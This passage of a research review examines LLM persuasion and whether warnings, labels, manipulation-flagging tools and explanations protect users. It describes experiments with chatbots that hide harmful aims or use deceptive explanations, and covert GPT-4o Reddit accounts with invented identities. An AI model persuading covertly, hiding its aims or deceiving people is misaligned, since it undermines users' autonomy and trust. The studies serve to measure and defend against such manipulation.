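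A message has to reach people before they can accept it, and reaching them costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both steps when they compared chatbots with ordinary political campaigning. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than one might expect given how cheaply a chatbot can produce arguments. Simon concludes that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

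The 2026 American midterm elections offer some support for this. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

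The election results are weaker evidence than the reply rates, because many other things affect an election and an advertisement made with AI is very different from a conversation with an AI. Tadepalli also argues that people don't see effective AI persuasion around them online. That is reasonable for clumsy fake accounts, but it can't rule out persuasion that works because people don't recognise it. A campaign chatbot has to win strangers' attention, whereas an assistant like the one in the UBI experiment already has the user's attention and needs only a suitable occasion to persuade.

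Laboratory studies have begun to measure behaviour as well as opinions, with mixed results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Linch objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the donations were fractions of a pound, so people may have had little reason to resist.

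In another experiment (Cheung, 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*), people discussed a donation with an AI or human adviser, or received no advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups, even though participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. This is compatible with the other study's results, because Cheung's chatbots were advisers, while the other study's were there to raise money. Participants also rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones, so people can notice that an adviser flatters them and still trust it more.

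Linch thinks current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness, and gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments. But Linch also describes a case outside the laboratory where hidden persuasion seems to have worked very well. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of human users.

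The Reddit users knew that someone was trying to change their minds, because they had asked for it, but they did not know that they were talking to an AI or that its life stories were false. The accounts did not need to steer the conversation toward their subject. An assistant has fewer chances to persuade without steering in ordinary chats. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%.

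## Whether warnings and labels help

People often miss hidden persuasion, and an obvious remedy is to tell them about it. The European Union's AI Act has required a version of this since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Researchers have tested such notices, along with warnings that an assistant may be biased, mistaken or trying to persuade. Some notices roughly halved a chatbot's influence, and others had no measurable effect.

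### Why a warning might work

Much of this research starts from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people who recognise a persuasion tactic use what they know about such tactics to judge the persuader and decide how to respond. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied forewarning, in which people learn of a persuasion attempt in advance, in 1977, and Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reported two meta-analyses of forewarning experiments in 2003. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, draw on all three works for the idea that recognising someone's intent to persuade creates resistance.

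If this is right, a notice should help only when it reveals something people hadn't realised. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite research on sponsored Facebook posts that fits this. Disclosure changed people's responses when it revealed a persuasive intent they hadn't recognised, and added little when the intent was obvious.

People who recognise an attempt to persuade them can also argue back, which makes them recall the reasons for their own view. They seem to argue back less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Participants who thought they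 were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so they apparently saw little point in arguing with it. Tomaino reports that participants argued more, and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank, when researchers told them the AI could change its position or gave them the goal of persuading it. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a message that people couldn't answer.

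### Warnings about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments to test a four-sentence warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

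Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the Grok experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points out of 100 and the more specific one by 3.5, but the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about three points.

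The warning probably worked, but the figure of one half is less certain than its interval indicates. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning reduced movement by 2.06 points, compared with an average movement of 8.42 points among unwarned people. That is about a quarter, although the two averages may weight the experiments differently. Percentages are also unstable in small groups, and the Grok experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If an unwarned group moved a lot by chance, the warning would look very effective on that topic, and the pooling method would tend to give that topic more weight.

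The true percentage could also be higher. People with extreme opinions tend to give more moderate answers when asked again, so part of the 8.42 points may not have been persuasion. In that case, the warning removed a larger share of the persuasion that did occur.

Orchinik and Rand report what happened to people's attitudes, but not whether they noticed the model's slant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both in July 2026, when 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide this goal, though all participants knew they were hearing from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no notice, another saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the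 order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who read the instructions agreed more strongly that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale) and rated the conversation as more manipulative (by 0.62). They also said they had argued against the chatbot more, and they thought worse of the campaign behind it. But they had just read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so their greater awareness doesn't show that they could detect persuasion from its answers.

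A disclosure like this depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A company with a hidden aim is unlikely to publish its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audits. The general warning avoids this problem because a regulator could require it on every assistant, but it would then also appear beside fair answers.

### Labels that name only the author

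The "AI-generated" label by itself had no measurable effect in the British experiment. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. Most likely, the label made no difference because people learned nothing from it. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

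That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also failed when people didn't already know who the author was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest weren't told who the author was. Of the last group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

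The messages moved people by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no author (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This rules out the label halving the effect, which would have required a drop of almost five points.

Learning who wrote a message may not give people a reason to suspect a motive. The word "expert" in the label could also have added authority, offsetting any distrust of AI. The result fits Tomaino's finding that an AI has no special advantage when people can't reply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. That finding is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's results.

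Some earlier studies found that AI labels do hurt a message, but many measured what people thought of the message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, yet were as willing as before to use its advice. In another, people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written, although the messages were highly effective.

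*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports the same split in an experiment on a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. After a disclosure halfway through the session, people rated the chatbot as much less persuasive, but the direction of their attitude change stayed about the same. Everyone received the disclosure at the same point, so the lower ratings may have had another cause, such as tiredness.

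### Arguing with an AI that is right

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that mainstream economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

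Before the conversation, two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. To strengthen the warning, the researchers also gave one of these groups facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. A third group read a milder notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A control group read nothing.

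On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 in the group with the strongest warning. That warning reduced the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the version without Altman reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The milder notice had significantly less effect than either partisan warning.

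To find out how people resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they were not clearly more dismissive. This is the opposite of the passivity Tomaino observed, and together the two sets of experiments suggest that some warnings work by getting people to argue with the AI again. The arguing may not have caused the resistance, however. Distrust of the AI may have led some people both to argue more and to change their views less, and the partisan warnings also appealed to party loyalty.

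The strongest warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust. These results are closer than they seem. If answers on a 100-point scale have a typical standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, the warning reduced trust by 2 to 2.5 points. Orchinik and Rand estimated a drop of 0.83 points, and their confidence interval includes drops of up to 2.35 points.

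### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Many assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which is different from a warning that they may be trying to persuade. The best evidence on this kind of notice comes from a simulated medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. People with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In a follow-up experiment, people kept making the AI's errors after it was switched off.

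In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) added notices to this task in three experiments. In one, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The other two used a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image on which the AI gave wrong advice.

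| Experiment | Notice | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

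Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's errors rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this, because the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance.

The same general warning cut errors by about 12 points in the second experiment and by only 3 in the third while the AI was on. The group sizes and spreads imply 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 22 points for the second experiment and −9 to 15 for the third, so the two results are compatible. Their average suggests the warning prevented a little over a quarter of these errors.

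In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped, but the direct test of the warning, comparing the warned and unwarned groups, found no significant difference.

Noticing the AI's errors didn't reliably protect people. In the second experiment, 81.6% of unwarned people said they had spotted errors in its advice, compared with 93% of warned people. In the first, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice most often, even though their estimate of its error rate, 22.3%, was closer to the true 16.7% than either of the other groups' estimates.

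### Why the results differ

The next table shows how much each notice reduced people's movement, or their errors in the medical task, compared with no notice. A negative figure means an increase. Except for the percentages published by Orchinik and Rand and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the figures are rough calculations from the reported results and treat the effect without a notice as exactly known.

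| Notice | Experiment | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 52% | 34% to 71% |
| LLMs may persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| The AI can be biased and wrong | Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | 42% | 10% to 75% |
| The AI is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% | 16% to 40% |
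| A warning and "Sponsored" labels | Salvi and colleagues | 17% | −11% to 44% |
| The AI can be biased and wrong | Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | 9% | −25% to 42% |
| "AI-generated" | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0% | −17% to 16% (90% interval) |
| Written by an expert AI | Gallegos and colleagues | −1% | −20% to 18% |

The results for labels of AI authorship clearly rule out the possibility that the labels halved persuasion. The results for "Sponsored" labels and for the notice in the third medical experiment rule out a halving only narrowly, and either notice could have had a smaller but worthwhile effect. In the autocomplete experiment, warnings failed whether they came before or after writing, but the experiment may have been too small to rule out a halving.

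Differences in precision therefore explain some of the conflict, but the wording of the notices seems to matter too. The two most effective political notices raised the possibility of a motive, while the AI labels named only a source. This difference could also explain why a general warning that mentioned manipulation worked in Orchinik and Rand's study, while a general notice that described AI systems as imperfect but "helpful tools" did little in DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

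Whether a warning or label helps probably also depends on the task. In a political conversation, people usually start with an opinion and can defend it against the chatbot. Someone choosing a book has no such opinion, and has little else to go on if they discount the assistant's advice. People who write with autocomplete aren't arguing with anyone.

The effect of timing is harder to judge because most of the successful warnings came before the conversation, and few experiments varied when the warning appeared. In the autocomplete experiment, a notice shown after people had finished writing didn't work. However, Costello and colleagues undid a misleading chatbot's effect afterwards by rebutting its specific claims. A late warning may need to replace the arguments people have already absorbed, not just put them on guard as an early one can.

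Warnings may also change what people report more than what they think. Someone who has just read about manipulation may understate how much their view changed to avoid appearing gullible. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment only partly addresses this problem, because just one of its five outcome questions was a decision about which charity should receive $100. In the e-book experiment, where people made an actual choice, the effect of the warning and labels was smaller and uncertain.

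All these experiments also tested people's reactions to a notice they had just seen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. If a warning appeared in every conversation, people could soon start to ignore it, as they do with cookie banners.

### Resistance without discrimination

A warning can make people harder to persuade without teaching them to recognise slant. This matters because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warnings made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs when corrected. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots always argued for one side, so their experiments can't show whether warned people would also have learned less from a fair assistant. The stable trust ratings are mildly reassuring, but people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular good answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people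 more discerning rather than more sceptical overall.

A warning that makes readers resist all answers, slanted or not, does more harm when slanted answers are rare. If 95 of every 100 conversations make people's beliefs 10 points more accurate and the other five make them 10 points less accurate, a warning that halves the effect of every conversation prevents 25 points of harm and loses 475 points of benefit. The harm prevented would equal the benefit lost only if half of all conversations were harmful. The warning makes more sense where slant is common or where being misled does much more damage than missing good advice.

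Of these experiments, only the medical task tested good and bad advice from the same AI, and there the warning improved people's ability to tell the two apart. In the second experiment, warned people rejected more of the wrong advice but no more of the correct advice. Both groups made errors on 6% of equally difficult images with correct advice. Measured this way, discrimination (d′) rose from about 2.1 to 2.5.

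But participants in this task could check the advice by looking at the picture, and people without the AI rarely made mistakes. For the traveller reading a slanted hotel comparison, a warning would help only if it prompted them to look up the missing prices. Otherwise, it could only make them trust all comparisons less, including fair ones.

A longer lesson might teach people what to look for. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an interactive tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose the responses that earn the highest reward, which shows them how a model can learn to persuade. Half of the 274 participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered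 them toward featured hotels.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with a wide confidence interval of 1% to 66%. The AI succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. This looks more like general resistance than an ability to tell appeals apart. Fan and colleagues see a hint of that ability in the amounts people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82).

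These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they don't show whether the tutorial helped people decide which request to accept. If it did, it should have reduced payments to the AI with no cause more than donations to the charity. With about 46 people for each combination of lesson and situation, the experiment could detect only a very large difference between the two reductions.

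## Whether explanations and highlighting help

A general warning leaves readers to work out which parts of an answer to distrust, but an explanation can be more specific. A separate tool can highlight a phrase and name the tactic behind it, or the assistant can give reasons for its own answer. Such annotations tend to make people more suspicious, while an assistant's own reasons usually make them more willing to accept its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

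### Annotating a manipulative assistant

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that annotates a chatbot's replies during the conversation. They interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype, and found that they rarely used a side panel listing every tactic because it was overwhelming. The final version therefore shows little unless the user asks for more.

After the assistant's third reply, DISARM shows a warning in the middle of the screen that the chatbot could be manipulative. A short tutorial then introduces the other features. Any reply that contains a manipulative tactic has a small tag underneath that labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic (one of 17, such as flattery or an appeal to authority), explains how it may work on the reader and describes the hidden aim it may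 serve. Users can also open a summary of the whole conversation showing the share of replies that contain manipulative tactics, and which tactics and aims have appeared so far.

The researchers tested DISARM on 488 people in the United States, who asked an assistant for advice on a topic such as managing money. The assistant always had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person toward high-risk financial decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use DISARM and the other 250 to use an ordinary chat window. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

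People who saw no annotations moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, while people who saw them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.9 to 16.3 points, so the annotations removed between half and all of the movement. They also changed people's opinions of the assistant and its advice.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Without annotations | With annotations |
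|---|---|---|
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| The advice was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.20 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| The assistant had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The assistant was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The assistant was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |

Smith and colleagues did not publish people's guesses about the hidden aim, so it is unclear how many worked it out unaided. Some indirect evidence suggests that many did not. When the researchers revealed the aim, people without annotations raised their bias rating by 0.98 points, to 5.28, and more often said in written comments that the aim was new to them. People with annotations raised theirs by only 0.30 and more often said that they had already suspected it.

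### How much of the 78% comes from the annotations

DISARM combines annotations with a plain warning. General warnings about manipulation, described in the previous section, roughly halved a chatbot's influence. No group in this experiment received only the warning, so the highlights and explanations may account for most of DISARM's effect or very little of it.

The choice of topics also affects the percentage. The researchers offered each person the topics that person had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Such extreme ratings tend to become more moderate even without persuasion, as in Orchinik and Rand's warning experiments, so DISARM may have removed an even larger share of the real influence.

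A more serious limitation is that DISARM took its annotations from the assistant's own plan for each reply, which named any tactic and hidden aim, so it didn't have to detect anything. A company trying to hide its aims wouldn't share that plan. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test annotations separately from a detector's accuracy, and because their LLM classifier had proved unreliable. Their result therefore estimates what annotations could achieve if a tool correctly identified the assistant's tactics and aims.

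Because nobody used an honest assistant, the experiment also can't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more distrustful. Some distrust may have spread to AI assistants in general. By the end of the study, belief that they have users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale among people who used DISARM, compared with 0.06 among the others. But three other measures of general trust, including whether AI gives useful advice, fell by similar amounts in both groups.

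### What people did with the annotations

The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from people with DISARM into 16 types of response, which fall into five groups. A message could belong to more than one.

| What the message did | Types of response | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Went along | Ordinary cooperative replies; very short replies | 40.5% |
| Argued with the content | Questioning the logic; objecting that the advice didn't fit the person's own situation or values; giving a counterexample; asking for sources | 28.4% |
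| Redirected the assistant | Asking for something more specific; refusing a suggestion; asking for the other side; telling it to drop a line of argument | 24.0% |
| Expressed a feeling | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | Pointing out a pattern of bias; asking if it was being manipulative; ordering it to stop | 4.6% |

People argued with the assistant's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives, although the annotations were mostly about motives. One person who did challenge its motives wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery". Smith and colleagues conclude that being aware of persuasion doesn't always lead people to actively resist it.

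The figures probably understate how much people resisted once they had seen the annotations, because the average person sent about eight messages, roughly three of them before the first notice. The researchers didn't code the messages of people without DISARM, so the table can't show how much of the arguing was due to the annotations. People who went along with the assistant more often tended to move further toward the harmful belief (r = 0.28), but someone who already found the assistant convincing had less reason to argue with it.

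### A tool that sees only the text

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a tool that has no inside knowledge of each reply. A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks the assistant's latest message for manipulation. If it detects any, an animated dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected tactic, and asks a question meant to make the user reconsider.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group got no help. In two groups, the dog barked during the conversation to alert users. Users in one of these groups could dismiss the alert, while those in the other had to write a reply. The last two groups learned about the tactics beforehand and got no alerts.

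People without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for people who had alerts they could dismiss, 63.0% for people who had to write a reply, and about 60% for people who had a lesson beforehand. Half of the unaided group chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of the dismissible-alert group. Only the dismissible alerts had a statistically significant effect, but 30 people per group is too few to rank the methods, and the lessons may also have helped.

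The alerts changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. People with dismissible alerts flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% for unaided people. Some may have seen no need to flag a message that an alert had already marked. But the group with alerts also rated manipulation as no more present afterwards than the unaided group did. Perhaps an interruption is enough to stop people accepting a suggestion automatically, even if it doesn't convince them that anything is wrong.

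In the group with dismissible alerts, about one in three of the dog's alerts was false. The dog flagged 87% of the messages that the researchers had scripted to be manipulative, but also 23% of the neutral ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.9, well below the 3.2 of the two researchers who checked the same kind of messages by hand. An assistant that sent only neutral messages would still trigger about six alerts in 28 messages.

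A real assistant might also be harder to monitor. The detector's definition of brand bias was several sentences for one option and a single sentence for the other, almost exactly what the researchers had instructed the assistant to write. This match probably helped the detector do so much better than the classifier in the DISARM study, which had to identify subtler tactics.

### What a false annotation could do

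The compliance figures for AI Watchdog cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't show whether false alerts led people to reject good advice. Experiments in which an AI comments on news headlines offer some evidence that false alerts could have this effect.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could change their answer. The label was wrong about half the time. Half of the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw a short explanation by GPT-3.

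Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the published figures are a drop of 1.72 points for the wrong verdict and another 0.72 for the explanation. These may be differences from the effects on false headlines, because the statistical model includes interaction terms. If so, the actual drops were about 1.0 and 0.4. Either way, a wrong verdict with a false explanation made people doubt accurate information more than a wrong verdict alone. A mistaken annotation could have a similar effect, and one with a persuasive explanation might do more harm than a small tag.

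Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. An honest explanation often confirms what the reader already believes, which leaves little room for the rating to move, so the larger change doesn't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better written.

People could sometimes resist a deceptive explanation if its logic was faulty. In one example, the AI supported a headline about a television network's plans to expand by saying that the network had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the network plans to expand, and a reader can see this without looking anything up. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, the estimated difference was 0.31 points, but it could be due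 to chance, and the faulty logic didn't make the wrong verdict any less convincing.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia, and its examples show how hard it is to label truth reliably. The researchers labeled "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the main results, which come from the headlines.

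### Helpful until the AI is wrong

Explanations from an AI that is usually right can be useful. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One group had no help. Three other groups saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, or both. A fifth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

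People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with an explanation from GPT-3.5. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. But GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on only 78% of the claims, and how much its explanations helped depended on whether its verdict was right.

| Help | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
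|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people were right 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice that the wrong ones needed more checking. The unaided group scored 49%, but with only 16 people in each group, the 14-point gap is uncertain (the 95% interval, estimated from the spread of scores, is roughly −3 to 31 points). The gap between showing one explanation and showing explanations for both sides is clearer.

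Having the passages as evidence didn't fully offset the effect of a wrong explanation. People given both took longer than anyone else but still judged only 43% of these claims correctly.

The table also shows what two-sided explanations cost. People with a single explanation can follow the AI's verdict, which is a good strategy when the AI is usually right. If p is the share of claims on which it is right, a single explanation leads to more correct judgments when

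$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.73p + 0.56(1-p),$$

which means when p is above 60%. By the same calculation, a single explanation beats the passages when p is above about 70%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so on ordinary questions the simpler explanation may well be better. This reasoning fails for an assistant with a hidden aim, because it can be right about almost everything and misleading on the one point that matters to whoever instructed it.

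### Reasons for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations on problems that their participants could hardly check. They showed high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of them correctly. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

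Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced while working on the problem), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates and d′ values below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
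|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full trace were just as accurate as those who read two-sided explanations, at 60.4%, and had a slightly higher d′. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Full-trace readers had a lower threshold for accepting answers, so they accepted more right and wrong ones. Two-sided explanations would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

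All the differences in discrimination are uncertain. Each group had 25 people, and the 6.6 percentage point gap in accuracy between two-sided explanations and no explanation could easily be due to chance. AI developers have also studied AI-written critiques and debates between models as ways to help people supervise AI.

### What a reader can check

These results make more sense if an explanation can either give readers something to test or just make the answer sound well supported. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, about 41% of the people who saw through a wrong explanation did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds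 like it's actually agreeing with the claim." People who trusted wrong explanations often said that the explanations looked convincing, especially if they quoted Wikipedia, or that they themselves knew nothing about the subject.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. An explanation that shows the path through a maze can make checking that easy, but a page of unfamiliar physics usually can't.

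Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with right and wrong answers from a fictional assistant. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so this result may partly reflect the particular questions.

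Citing a source can also make people trust an answer more, even if they never check the source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

Showing people an AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily help them check its answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew a crucial fact, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they could see its reasoning. Agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra length made almost no difference, so people may have responded mainly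 to the presence of reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested reasoning that contained deliberate errors and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when they missed the errors.

All of these experiments used answers that were right or wrong. Slanted answers are harder to judge, because the reasons given may be true, consistent and well sourced. If the traveller in the hotel example asked the assistant why it preferred the Alder, it could mention the short walk from the station and link to a map. Checking the map would confirm the short walk but reveal nothing about the price. The traveller would need an explanation that included the case for the Birch, or a separate tool that flagged the missing prices.

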